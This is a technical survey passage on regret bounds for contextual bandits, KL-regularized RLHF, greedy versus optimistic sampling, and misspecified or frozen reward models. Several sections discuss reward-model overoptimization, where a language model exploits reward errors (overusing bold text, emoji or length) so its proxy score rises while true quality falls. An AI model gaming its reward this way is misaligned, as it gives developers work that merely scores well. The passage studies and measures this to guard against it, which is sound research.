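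They prove that the ordinary eluder dimension of the excess losses can grow exponentially with S. The exponent in their lower bound is at most S/4,300, so this growth becomes noticeable only when S and d are in the thousands. At small enough scales, the localized eluder dimension is of order d for every S, up to logarithmic factors.

The resulting regret bound has a term of order d√(c⋆T), up to logarithms and factors of S, where c⋆ is the expected cost of the best arm. A factor of e^S appears only in terms that grow polylogarithmically with T. The bound is therefore polylogarithmic in T when c⋆ = 0, but it does not use a gap.

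Localization alone would not solve the problem with the ReLU neuron. The lower bound by Li, Foster and colleagues holds at every small scale ε and increases as ε shrinks, so there are more surprises close to the zero function.

### What is known for realistic networks

A class of networks that can reproduce a single ReLU neuron with a bias contains all the functions in that example, so its eluder dimension and star number are at least as large as the example's. For such networks, these two measures cannot give a useful logarithmic bound that holds for every distribution of contexts.

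The bound could still be small for the contexts that occur in practice. Under regularity conditions, the disagreement coefficient grows only polylogarithmically for many function classes that depend smoothly on their parameters, but ReLU networks do not depend smoothly on their weights. No one seems to have calculated the coefficient for a realistic network and a real distribution of contexts. The effective dimension is easier to calculate for a given network and dataset, but it describes the tangent kernel rather than the trained network.

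Even with a coefficient of 1, the bound would still contain the factor ln|F|. A network whose p weights are 32-bit numbers can represent at most 2^(32p) functions, so ln|F| is at most about 22p. The networks in the NeuralUCB experiments have 420 weights, which makes this limit about 9,300. With four arms and a gap of 0.1, K ln|F| / Δ is then about 373,000. A learner that loses 0.1 with each wrong choice could not lose that much in 3.7 million rounds. Counting functions may greatly overstate a network's complexity, but a smaller bound would need a better measure.

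AdaCB would also be very slow with a neural network. To find the candidate arms in one context, the learner has to fit the reward model repeatedly with different weights on the data. For a convex class, such as linear functions, this takes on the order of K fits, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a general class, it takes on the order of KT² fits, or about a billion for ten arms and 10,000 rounds. The theory also assumes that each fit finds the best function in the class, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

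## Reward models in language-model training

Developers who train a language model with a reward model usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If regret includes this penalty, it can grow logarithmically without a gap, even when several responses tie for best.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses to prompts, people or programs judge the responses, and training makes the better ones more likely. This is a contextual bandit in which the prompt is the context x and the response is the arm a. The language model is the learner's policy π, which gives each response a probability π(a | x). After each round, the learner refits a reward model R̂ to all the feedback so far. The theory assumes that prompts arrive at random from a fixed distribution and that the true expected rewards R⋆(x, a) lie between 0 and 1.

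A policy that only maximizes R̂ also exploits its errors. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give the example of a language model that overuses bold text or emoji because the reward model scores them highly. Developers therefore penalize distance from a reference policy π_ref, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. The KL-regularized objective is

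J(π) = E[R⋆(x, a)] − (1/η) · KL(π, π_ref)

KL(π, π_ref) is the average of ln(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) over prompts and over responses drawn from π. A small η means a strong penalty, so the policy has to stay close to the reference.

Exactly one policy maximizes J. It is called the Gibbs policy:

π⋆(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp(η R⋆(x, a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy remains random however well the learner knows the rewards. Suppose there are two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy picks each half of the time. With η = 1, the Gibbs policy picks the better one with probability 0.731. With η = 5, the probability is 0.993.

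Regularized regret is the sum of J(π⋆) − J(πₜ) over all rounds, where πₜ is the learner's policy in round t.

### Why no gap is necessary

Suppose η = 1 and the reward model underestimates the better of these two responses by 0.1. The Gibbs policy for the estimated rewards then chooses that response with probability 0.711 instead of 0.731. The expected reward falls by 0.0201, but the penalty also falls by 0.0191 because the policy is closer to the reference, so the net loss is 0.0010.

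| Error in the first reward | Probability of the better response | Loss in J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.690 | 0.0042 |
| 0.1 | 0.711 | 0.0010 |
| 0.05 | 0.721 | 0.00025 |

Halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter because J is smooth and has zero slope at its maximum, π⋆. A small deviation from π⋆ therefore lowers J by an amount proportional to the square of the deviation.

A bandit algorithm that plays the arm with the highest estimate switches abruptly from one arm to another. If two arms have expected rewards of 0.59 and 0.50, an error of 0.1 can make it play the worse arm and lose 0.09 per round. A gap between the expected rewards helps because sufficiently small errors then don't change the choice. The Gibbs policy changes gradually, so it doesn't need a gap. If both responses had a reward of 0.5 and the estimate for one were off by 0.1, the loss would be about 0.0012.

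Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, derive an exact formula for the loss. If π̂ is the Gibbs policy for the estimate R̂, then

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = ηγ · E[Var(R̂ − R⋆)]

for some γ between 0 and 1. The variance is over responses drawn from the Gibbs policy for the intermediate reward γR̂ + (1 − γ)R⋆. For small errors, γ is close to 1/2. In the example, the variance is about 0.1² · 0.731 · 0.269 = 0.00197, and half of that is 0.00098. An error that raises the estimates for all responses to a prompt equally has no variance and costs nothing, because it leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged.

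The variance is never larger than the mean squared error, so the loss in a round is at most η · E[(R̂ − R⋆)²]. If the reward error after t rounds is about 1/√t, the loss is at most about η/t in round t and about η ln T in total over T rounds. For 100,000 rounds and η = 1, the squared errors add up to about 12, while the unsquared errors add up to about 630.

The reward model must be accurate on the responses the Gibbs policy is likely to pick, but the learner gets feedback only on responses it has already tried. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they handle this mismatch.

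### Coverage by the reference policy

Zhao and colleagues' 2024 paper assumes that the reference policy already tries a wide enough range of responses. For any two candidate reward functions, the squared difference at any prompt and response must be at most D², the coverage coefficient, times their average squared difference under the reference policy. If two functions differ only on one prompt-response pair that occurs once in 1,000 rounds, D² is at least 1,000. For linear rewards with d features, a suitable reference policy makes D² of order d.

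The algorithm has two stages. With N candidate functions, the learner first draws on the order of η²D² ln N responses from the reference policy and collects feedback on them. This brings the reward error below 1/η everywhere. The Gibbs policy for the first reward model then gives every response at least e⁻⁴ times the probability it has under any intermediate policy in the proof. In the second stage, the learner draws another η ln N / ε responses from this Gibbs policy and refits the reward model to all the data. The resulting policy has a loss of order ε.

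With η = 1, D² = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, each stage takes about 1,000 · ln N responses if we ignore constants. Earlier analyses did not use the smoothness of J and required on the order of 1/ε² responses, which is a million even without other factors.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that for η > 4 and ε < 1/256, some problems require on the order of

min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · ln N

rounds. The penalty therefore speeds up learning only when the target ε is below 1/η. These results count the feedback needed for one good policy and do not bound the regret along the way.

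### Optimism with a penalty

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the coverage condition and proved the first logarithmic regret bound for KL-regularized contextual bandits. Their algorithm adds a bonus b(x, a) to the least-squares estimate and uses the Gibbs policy for the sum:

πₜ₊₁(a | x) ∝ π_ref(a | x) · exp(η(R̂(x, a) + b(x, a)))

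The bonus is a confidence width, which is large where functions that fit the past data disagree. This algorithm is also called KL-UCB, but it is unrelated to the KL-UCB for ordinary bandits. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regularized regret is at most of order

η · d · ln(NT/δ),

where d is now a version of the eluder dimension that adds up squared surprises over T rounds instead of counting them. This version cannot exceed T. For linear functions, it is of order ln T times the number of features.

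Earlier proofs used optimism as in UCB1 and bounded the loss in each round by twice the bonus. They threw away the part of the comparison that contains the penalty. The bonuses add up to order √T, so the regret bound did too. Zhao and colleagues keep the penalty terms. Since R̂ + b is at least R⋆ everywhere with high probability, they can bound the loss by an average over the learner's own policy:

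J(π⋆) − J(πₜ) ≤ 4η · E[b(x, a)²], with a drawn from πₜ

The sum of the squared bonuses grows only logarithmically if d also grows only logarithmically. In the linear model, a gap of Δ led to the same kind of sum, multiplied by 4/Δ. With the penalty, the factor is 4η, so η replaces 1/Δ.

The 2025 paper also covers tasks with H successive steps, where the regret bound contains an extra factor of H².

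To compute the bonus for one prompt and response, the learner must search for two functions that agree on the past data but differ as much as possible on that pair. This search is easy for linear functions but rarely practical for neural networks.

### Greedy sampling

The bonus is unnecessary for logarithmic regret. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse a learner that just uses the Gibbs policy for its current estimate. They call this greedy sampling, although the policy is still random.

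In an ordinary bandit, a greedy learner can stop trying the best arm after one unlucky trial. Under a KL penalty, greedy sampling draws from a Gibbs policy, which gives every response at least e^(−η) times its probability under the reference policy if the reward estimates lie between 0 and 1. For η = 1, this is 37 percent of the reference probability. The penalty therefore ensures that responses with low estimates are still sampled, just as the ln t in UCB1's index ensures that rarely tried arms are tried again.

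Wu and colleagues study feedback in the form of comparisons. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and a person says which is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(R⋆(x, a₁) − R⋆(x, a₂)))).

A response with reward 1 therefore beats one with reward 0 in 73 percent of comparisons. The learner fits R̂ by maximum likelihood. Comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards, which is enough because the Gibbs policy depends only on those differences.

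The paper also covers preferences that no reward function can describe, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The learner then looks for the equilibrium of a game between two penalized policies, and regret measures how much its policy loses against the strongest opponent.

For both kinds of preferences, Wu and colleagues state a regret bound of order e^η · d · ln(NT/δ). Wang and colleagues traced the constants through the proofs and found a factor of ηe^(2η) for the Bradley–Terry model and ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η) for general preferences. These factors do not depend on T, but they make the bound much larger when η is large.

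### Removing the eluder dimension

The bound of Wang and colleagues for greedy sampling does not contain the eluder dimension at all. For feedback in the form of rewards, the regularized regret is with probability at least 1 − δ at most of order

η · e^(2η) · ln T · ln(NT/δ)

As before, the loss in round t is at most η times the mean squared error of R̂ on responses drawn from an intermediate Gibbs policy. Because the current R̂ is fitted by least squares, its mean squared errors under all earlier policies add up to at most 72 ln(2NT³/δ).

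The proof then compares the policies. For any two Gibbs policies with rewards between 0 and 1, the probabilities they give to the same response differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). The mean squared error in round t is therefore at most e^(2η) times the error under any earlier policy, and so at most e^(2η) times the average over the t − 1 earlier policies. This gives

mean squared error in round t ≤ 72 · e^(2η) · ln(2NT³/δ) / (t − 1),

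and summing over t produces the factor ln T.

The bound does not include the eluder dimension because past data always represent the next round reasonably well. Prompts come from a fixed distribution, and every earlier policy gave a reasonable probability to each response that matters now. The argument would fail if an adversary chose the prompts.

In the clinic with 1,000 types of patient and one possible exception, an ordinary bandit learner incurs regret each time it tests treatment B, which is usually worse by 0.1. With a uniform reference policy and η = 1, even the optimal policy π⋆ gives B to 47.5 percent of ordinary patients, so the tests add no regularized regret.

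The bound's usefulness depends on e^(2η). The greedy bound contains e^(2η) · ln T in place of the optimistic bound's eluder dimension d, so greedy sampling has the smaller bound only if d exceeds the value in the last column of this table.

| η | e^(2η) | e^(2η) · ln T for 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 85 |
| 5 | 22,026 | 254,000 |
| 10 | 485 million | 5.6 billion |

With η = 1, an eluder dimension d of 100 is enough to make the bound for greedy sampling smaller than the optimistic bound. With η = 5, the optimistic bound is smaller for every possible d over 100,000 rounds, because d cannot exceed the number of rounds T. For very large η, Wang and colleagues also prove an optimistic bound of order √(dT), up to logarithms, which does not depend on η.

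Even for η = 1, the constants are large. With 1,000 candidate functions and δ = 0.01, the greedy bound is about 311,000 after 100,000 rounds, although regularized regret cannot exceed η/2 per round, or 50,000 over those rounds. The bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 830,000 rounds. For η = 5, it is still above the maximum after a billion rounds.

The factor e^(2η) can also be too pessimistic. When there are two responses and the reference policy picks them equally often, the probabilities that two Gibbs policies give the same response differ by at most a factor of e^η. For η = 5, this lowers the bound from about 22,026 to about 148.

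Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model as for rewards. For general preferences, the bound contains e^(3η) instead of e^(2η).

### Greedy sampling and optimism in simulations

Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods on problems with six actions, five-dimensional contexts and η = 1. The regret curves had very similar shapes, but greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret.

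The simulation by Wang and colleagues used direct rewards, three contexts, three actions and only five candidate functions. They varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 and averaged ten runs of 5,000 rounds. For small and moderate η, greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic algorithm. For large η, it had higher regret because it could stay on a bad action for a long time.

The two studies differ on which method is better at η = 1. They used different feedback, and Wu and colleagues set the bonus multiplier by hand to 0.3 or 0.5 in the Bradley–Terry experiment. A larger bonus would cause more exploration, which is wasteful when the Gibbs policy already explores enough. Neither simulation involved a language model or a neural reward model.

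### Upper and lower bounds for K arms

Without contexts, the learner can use plain averages again, and the best possible regret is almost known. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the optimistic algorithm with a bonus of √(2 ln(TK/δ)/n) for an arm played n times. The table gives the paper's bounds on regularized regret, omitting logarithmic factors in K and 1/δ.

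| Strength of the penalty | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| η ≤ √(T/K) | ηK · ln² T | ηK · ln(T/(η²K)) |
| η ≥ √(T/K) | √(KT ln T) | √(KT) |

These are worst-case bounds, so the logarithmic rate in the first row holds whatever the gaps are.

One logarithm in the upper bound comes from summing each arm's squared widths, which shrink like 1/n, and the other comes from the bonus. Because the learner picks arms at random, a standard inequality for this randomness would add a term of order √T to a high-probability bound. Ji and colleagues avoid that extra term with a finer argument that uses how small the terms usually are.

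The lower bound shows that the logarithm is unavoidable here too. After t rounds, the learner cannot reliably detect differences of about √(K/t) in the rewards of many arms. Errors of this size add regret of order ηK/t per round, which sums to order ηK ln T over T rounds. The proof draws the rewards from a continuous range, which contains differences of every size, so that a single problem is hard at every t.

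At the boundary between the two rows, 1/η again plays the role of the gap Δ. An ordinary K-armed bandit is hardest when Δ is about √(K/T), and the penalty stops helping when 1/η falls below that value.

Ji and colleagues simulated four arms over a million rounds, which puts the boundary at η = 500. They tested η from 5 to 500, as well as no penalty, and took the highest regret over a range of gaps. Without a penalty, the regret grew like √T after the first 100 rounds. With a penalty, the growth slowed over time, and more so for smaller η.

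### What regularized regret leaves out

A learner can have zero regularized regret and still lose a constant amount of reward every round. In the example with rewards 1 and 0 and η = 1, the optimal policy π⋆ has zero regularized regret but picks the worse response with probability 0.269. Over 100,000 rounds, it earns about 26,900 less than a policy that always picks the better response. UCB1 would lose at most about 96 on the same two arms.

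The logarithmic bounds in this section show that the learner quickly approaches the best compromise between reward and distance from the reference policy, so they do not extend UCB1's guarantee to language models. That compromise is the right goal if the penalty on distance reflects something developers want, such as keeping abilities from earlier training. But if the penalty is only a safeguard against errors in the reward model, regularized regret does not count the reward lost to it.

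With a weaker penalty, meaning a larger η, π⋆ loses less reward. For two equally likely responses with a gap of Δ, its total loss stays roughly constant as T grows if η is about ln T / Δ. With T = 100,000 and a gap of 1, η is 11.5. The factor e^(2η) in the greedy bound is then T², or 10 billion, which makes that bound useless. The optimistic bound grows only in proportion to η, but it depends on the gap again because this choice of η does.

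The loss in J equals KL(πₜ, π⋆)/η, so regularized regret keeps growing until the learner has the probabilities of all responses right. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, instead measures the reward the learner would lose by always using the response that the current reward model ranks first. This temperature-zero regret is zero once the model ranks the best response first, even if its reward estimates are still inaccurate.

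Kang proves that for greedy sampling from comparisons, the expected total temperature-zero regret stays bounded as the number of rounds grows. The learner keeps trying all responses, so the probability that it ranks the wrong response first falls exponentially with the number of rounds. This does not contradict Lai and Robbins' lower bound, because temperature-zero regret ignores the responses that the learner samples to get feedback, even though users still receive the worse ones.

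The theorem requires a gap in every candidate reward function, not just in the true one. This is very restrictive. If a neural reward model's weights can vary continuously, and two settings of the weights rank different responses first for the same prompt, then two responses must tie for first place at some setting between them, which violates the condition. A network with continuously variable weights therefore satisfies the condition only if all settings agree on the best response for almost every prompt. The condition can hold for a finite set of well-separated functions.

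Kang acknowledges that the simulation does not meet this condition either, but its true rewards have a gap of at least 0.27. With six actions and η between 1 and 3, the temperature-zero regret per round fell almost to zero within 100 rounds. The proven constant is far larger than these results suggest. For comparisons of two responses, it contains a factor of e^(8ηB), where B is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the average for each prompt. With η = 3 and B = 1, this factor is about 26 billion.

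### Do the theorems cover neural reward models?

The contextual bounds on regularized regret assume that R⋆ belongs to a finite class of N reward functions, but a neural network with real-valued weights gives an infinite class. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 paper handles infinite classes with a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within a small error. The other proofs extend in the same way. If the weights and inputs are bounded and the activation function is continuous, the covering number is finite, so the results can formally apply to neural reward models.

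The greedy bound is more promising for networks because it depends on the network only through ln N. The optimistic bound depends on the eluder dimension, which can be in the billions for a single ReLU neuron with 20 inputs. That makes the bound useless over any realistic number of rounds.

But ln N is also huge for large networks. Each 32-bit weight can add up to 22 to it, so it can reach 22 billion for a reward model with a billion weights. The learner would need more rounds than that before the bound became informative. Zhao and colleagues point out that KL-regularized training improved a 52-billion-parameter version of Claude and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. A logarithmic rate fits this observation, but the theorems cannot explain why so few samples or steps were enough without a much better measure of a network's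 complexity.

The proofs also require the learner to find the best-fitting reward function in every round and to sample exactly from its Gibbs policy. Gradient descent does not guarantee the best fit. Rejection sampling can produce exact samples by drawing responses from the reference policy and accepting each with probability exp(η(R̂ − 1)). This takes at most e^η attempts per sample on average, which is about 2.7 for η = 1 and 22,000 for η = 10.

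Logarithmic regret depends most on realizability, the assumption that some function in the class matches R⋆. Without it, part of the reward error never goes away, and the square of that error adds to the regret in every round. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) extends the regularized setting to this case. A similar problem arises when developers stop updating the reward model, because its errors then stop shrinking.

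## Reward models that are wrong or no longer updated

Regret can grow linearly when developers stop updating a reward model or when realizability fails, which statisticians call misspecification.

### A frozen model

Suppose that a reward model R̂ differs from the true expected rewards R⋆ by at most ε on every arm, and that the learner always plays the arm â with the highest prediction. If a⋆ is the best arm, then

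R⋆(a⋆) ≤ R̂(a⋆) + ε ≤ R̂(â) + ε ≤ R⋆(â) + 2ε

The learner therefore loses at most 2ε per round, but it can lose nearly that much in every round. For the earlier two arms with expected rewards 0.9 and 0.8, a frozen model might predict 0.845 and 0.855. Each prediction is off by 0.055, so 2ε is 0.11. The learner always plays the worse arm and loses 0.1 per round, or 10,000 over 100,000 rounds, while UCB1 loses at most 921. Regret calculated from the model's predictions would be zero.

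If a frozen model's reward estimates are each off by at most ε, and the best arm's mean reward exceeds every other arm's by more than 2ε, the model ranks the best arm first. A learner that always picks the top-ranked arm then has zero regret. With errors of at most 0.045, for example, a gap larger than 0.09 is enough for this learner to do better than UCB1, which has to explore.

When the best arm depends on the context, a frozen model is usually right in some contexts and wrong in others. In the earlier example of two treatments and a blood test, a frozen model with error ε loses at most 2ε² per patient. With ε = 0.05, the total loss is up to 500 over 100,000 patients, and it still grows linearly with the number of patients.

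A KL penalty also reduces the loss without changing the growth rate. If the two arms are responses that the reference policy picks equally often and η = 1, the frozen model in the example adds 0.0015 per round to the regularized regret, or about 151 over 100,000 rounds.

### A linear model that cannot fit the rewards

A learner that keeps refitting its model can detect when an arm's rewards are lower than predicted, but it can only choose among the functions in its class. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) assume that some linear function of d features predicts every arm's expected reward to within ε. If the learner knew this function, its regret would be at most 2ε per round. They show that when it has to learn from rewards, its regret can be of order ε√d per round, up to logarithmic factors.

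A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. With 10,001 features, we can give each of a million arms a feature vector of length 1 so that the dot product of any two is at most about 0.105 in absolute value. Suppose one secret arm has an expected reward of 0.475 and all others have zero. With 0.475 times the secret arm's features as weights, a linear function predicts 0.475 for the secret arm and at most 0.05 in absolute value for the others, so it is accurate to within 0.05 on all million arms.

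The learner must find the arm to find this function, because all the other arms have a mean reward of zero. Trying the arms one by one takes about 500,000 rounds on average, and each failed attempt loses 0.475, almost five times 2ε.

Lattimore and colleagues also give an algorithm for a fixed set of K arms whose regret is at most of order

√(dT ln(KT)) + ε√d · T · ln T

Ignoring logarithms, the second term overtakes the first after 1/ε² rounds, or 10,000 rounds for ε = 0.01. The algorithm samples a small, well-chosen set of arms and fits a linear function to their rewards by least squares. Its prediction for any other arm is a weighted sum of the sampled rewards, and the absolute values of the weights can add up to √(2d). If every sampled arm has an error of ε and these errors all shift the prediction in the same direction, the prediction can be off by ε√(2d).

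Ordinary regression does not have this problem because new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. With n observations, its average squared error is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on the ε². A bandit learner looks for the arm with the highest reward, so it needs accurate predictions for individual arms, including unusual ones.

### Why optimism does not correct the error

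When the reward model is misspecified, a confidence interval can shrink until it excludes the true reward. Lattimore and colleagues construct an example where this happens to LinUCB even with noiseless rewards.

There are two features, and the best linear function has weights (0.5, −0.5). We take ε = 0.1 and a million rounds. In each round of the first half, the learner has only one arm, whose features alternate between (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The linear function predicts rewards of 0.05 and −0.05 for these arms, but the actual rewards are −0.05 and 0.05. The errors are only 0.1, but they reverse both signs, so the learner's weights approach (−0.5, 0.5).

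In the second half, the learner chooses between an arm with features (2, 1) and reward 0.5 and an arm whose features and reward are all zero. LinUCB predicts −0.50 for the better arm and adds a width of 0.37, which gives an index of −0.13. The other arm's index is 0, so LinUCB plays it in every remaining round and loses 250,000 in total. If we replace 0.1 with 0.01 throughout, the learner makes the same mistake in a game of 100 million rounds.

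A learner that knows ε can widen the interval by

ε · Σ |φᵀV⁻¹φₛ|,

where the sum runs over past rounds. In the example this adds about 3 to the better arm's index, so the learner tries it and discovers its reward. But a wider interval also makes bad arms look better, and the regret bound for this version still contains a term of order εT√(d ln T).

Even one badly modelled arm can be enough to cause linear regret. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that any algorithm with regret of order d√T on all linear problems, up to logarithmic factors, has linear regret on some problem where the model is wrong about a single arm. The proof starts with a linear problem with about √T arms. To keep its regret that low, the algorithm must play the worse arms so rarely that it hardly tries some of them. If one of those is actually the best, the algorithm will probably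 miss it. UCB1 avoids this failure by keeping a separate average for every arm.

More flexible models have the same weakness if they cannot fit the rewards. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) cites a regret lower bound of order εT for Gaussian-process bandits, which use kernels. The error term in Neural-LinUCB's regret bound can also grow linearly with T.

### When the error is small compared with the gap

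Logarithmic regret can return when the error is much smaller than the gap. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove this for an algorithm called DS-OFUL under the condition

2√d · ι · ε ≤ Δ,

where ι contains constants and logarithms of d, 1/Δ and 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is then of order d²/Δ, up to logarithmic factors, however long the game lasts. Setting δ = 1/T gives an expected regret of order d² ln T / Δ.

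DS-OFUL modifies OFUL to use a round's reward in the regression only if the confidence width at the chosen arm is above a threshold. The number of such rounds has a bound that does not depend on T, so the misspecification error cannot build up. In all other rounds, the width is small and the learner's total error is less than the gap Δ. A wrong choice would lose at least Δ, so the learner must be choosing the best arm. With a threshold above 0.1, DS-OFUL would have ignored all the misleading observations in the LinUCB example.

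Setting the threshold requires knowing Δ. Zhang and colleagues show that SupLinUCB, the linear algorithm by Chu and colleagues that groups past rounds, achieves a bound of the same order under a similar condition without requiring Δ.

They also prove a converse for problems where ε is above about Δ/√d, up to logarithms. While there are more arms than rounds, any algorithm can have regret of order ΔT. Once the rounds outnumber the arms, UCB1 achieves regret of order K ln T / Δ without using any features. A frozen model needs only ε < Δ/2, because its predictions are within ε of the truth by assumption. A learner that fits its own linear function needs a smaller ε, because its error can be √d times that of the best linear function.

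Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithms on 100 arms with 16 features, an error of 0.02 and a gap of about 0.18. The table shows the average regret over eight runs of 10,000 rounds.

| Algorithm | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OFUL | 405 | 4.9 |
| DS-OFUL, threshold 0.05 | 236 | 0 |
| DS-OFUL, threshold 0.13 | 1,790 | 174 |
| SupLinUCB | 748 | 0 |

Discarding data lowered the regret when the threshold was suitable, but too high a threshold left the learner with too little data. The theorem does not cover this experiment. For these settings and δ = 0.01, ι is about 340, so the theorem would allow an error of at most about 0.00007, and its regret bound is several billion. The condition for logarithmic expected regret also eventually fails for any fixed error, because ι then contains √(ln T), but this matters only in astronomically long games.

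*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) lets the model's error on an arm grow in proportion to how much worse that arm is than the best one, with a factor of order 1/√d. Regret of order √(dT), up to logarithms, is still possible even when the model is quite wrong about bad arms.

### Optimizing against a fixed reward model

Language models have too many possible responses to measure a reward model's largest error. Researchers instead use a fixed reward model to train policies or select responses, then check how the true reward changes. These experiments score policies without adding up regret over rounds. But if developers deploy a fixed policy that falls short of the best policy by a constant amount per response, its regret grows linearly.

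In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

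The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If s is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, their fitted formulas for the change in gold score are

s(α − βs) for best-of-n and s(α − β ln s) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at s = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that value of s, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

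Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Random errors alone would not explain the decline. If gold scores and errors were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of every increase in the proxy's score would be a real improvement, and the gold score would never decline.

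Larger proxy reward models and more data gave better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, though this result may depend on the training settings.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. The setup is meant to violate realizability, but the proxy also has limited data and is no longer updated, so we cannot tell from the decline how much of the error comes from misspecification.

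More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the amount of data more widely, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they took the highest average gold score over all n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly like √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost equally well, but √M and M fitted much worse. A developer without access to the gold score could not choose n this way, so the gain in practice may be smaller.

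Their theory gives a reason for such slow growth. It treats the rewards of different responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, so comparing two responses reveals nothing about any others. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

This suggests letting the policy's KL divergence from the reference grow as data accumulate, but only like ln M. The bound holds for any learner in this simplified model. For real reward models, which do generalize between responses, the growth rate was found empirically.

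The gold score can also fall when the reward comes from a written list of criteria. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes research on other possible patterns, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery. The pattern depends on whether the reward's errors favour the responses that optimization selects.

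### Penalizing uncertainty

Optimism works for UCB1 because new rewards correct an estimate that is too high. A frozen model gets no such correction, so it can make sense to subtract the uncertainty from its estimates instead of adding it.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this with best-of-n sampling. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When this network makes a large error on a response, the response is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. The true reward was whether the answer was correct, so the test did not need a gold model. The table shows the highest accuracy over all n and the accuracy at n = 512, both in percent.

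| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three benchmarks, although Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best, so the reward model's scores made the selection worse there. Yu and colleagues prove an advantage over best-of-n only for a simplified linear model. The small network's error is not a proven confidence width, so the method does not guarantee low regret.

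### Refitting the reward model

Collecting new feedback on the current policy's responses gives the reward model data where its errors matter most. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting the same total movement s into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by βs · ln k. The second round would add 0.69βs and the fourth only 0.29βs. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

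*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence if each round restarted training from the original policy. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained.

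Training each reward model on the data from all rounds worked best. Policies that continued from an over-optimized version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula does not describe policies that are restarted each round, because it assumes that each round continues where the last one ended.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and a language model with 9 billion parameters after every 64 comparisons. They also used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this approach matched a method that fitted the reward model once to 200,000 comparisons. Earlier methods with continual updates had collapsed during training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

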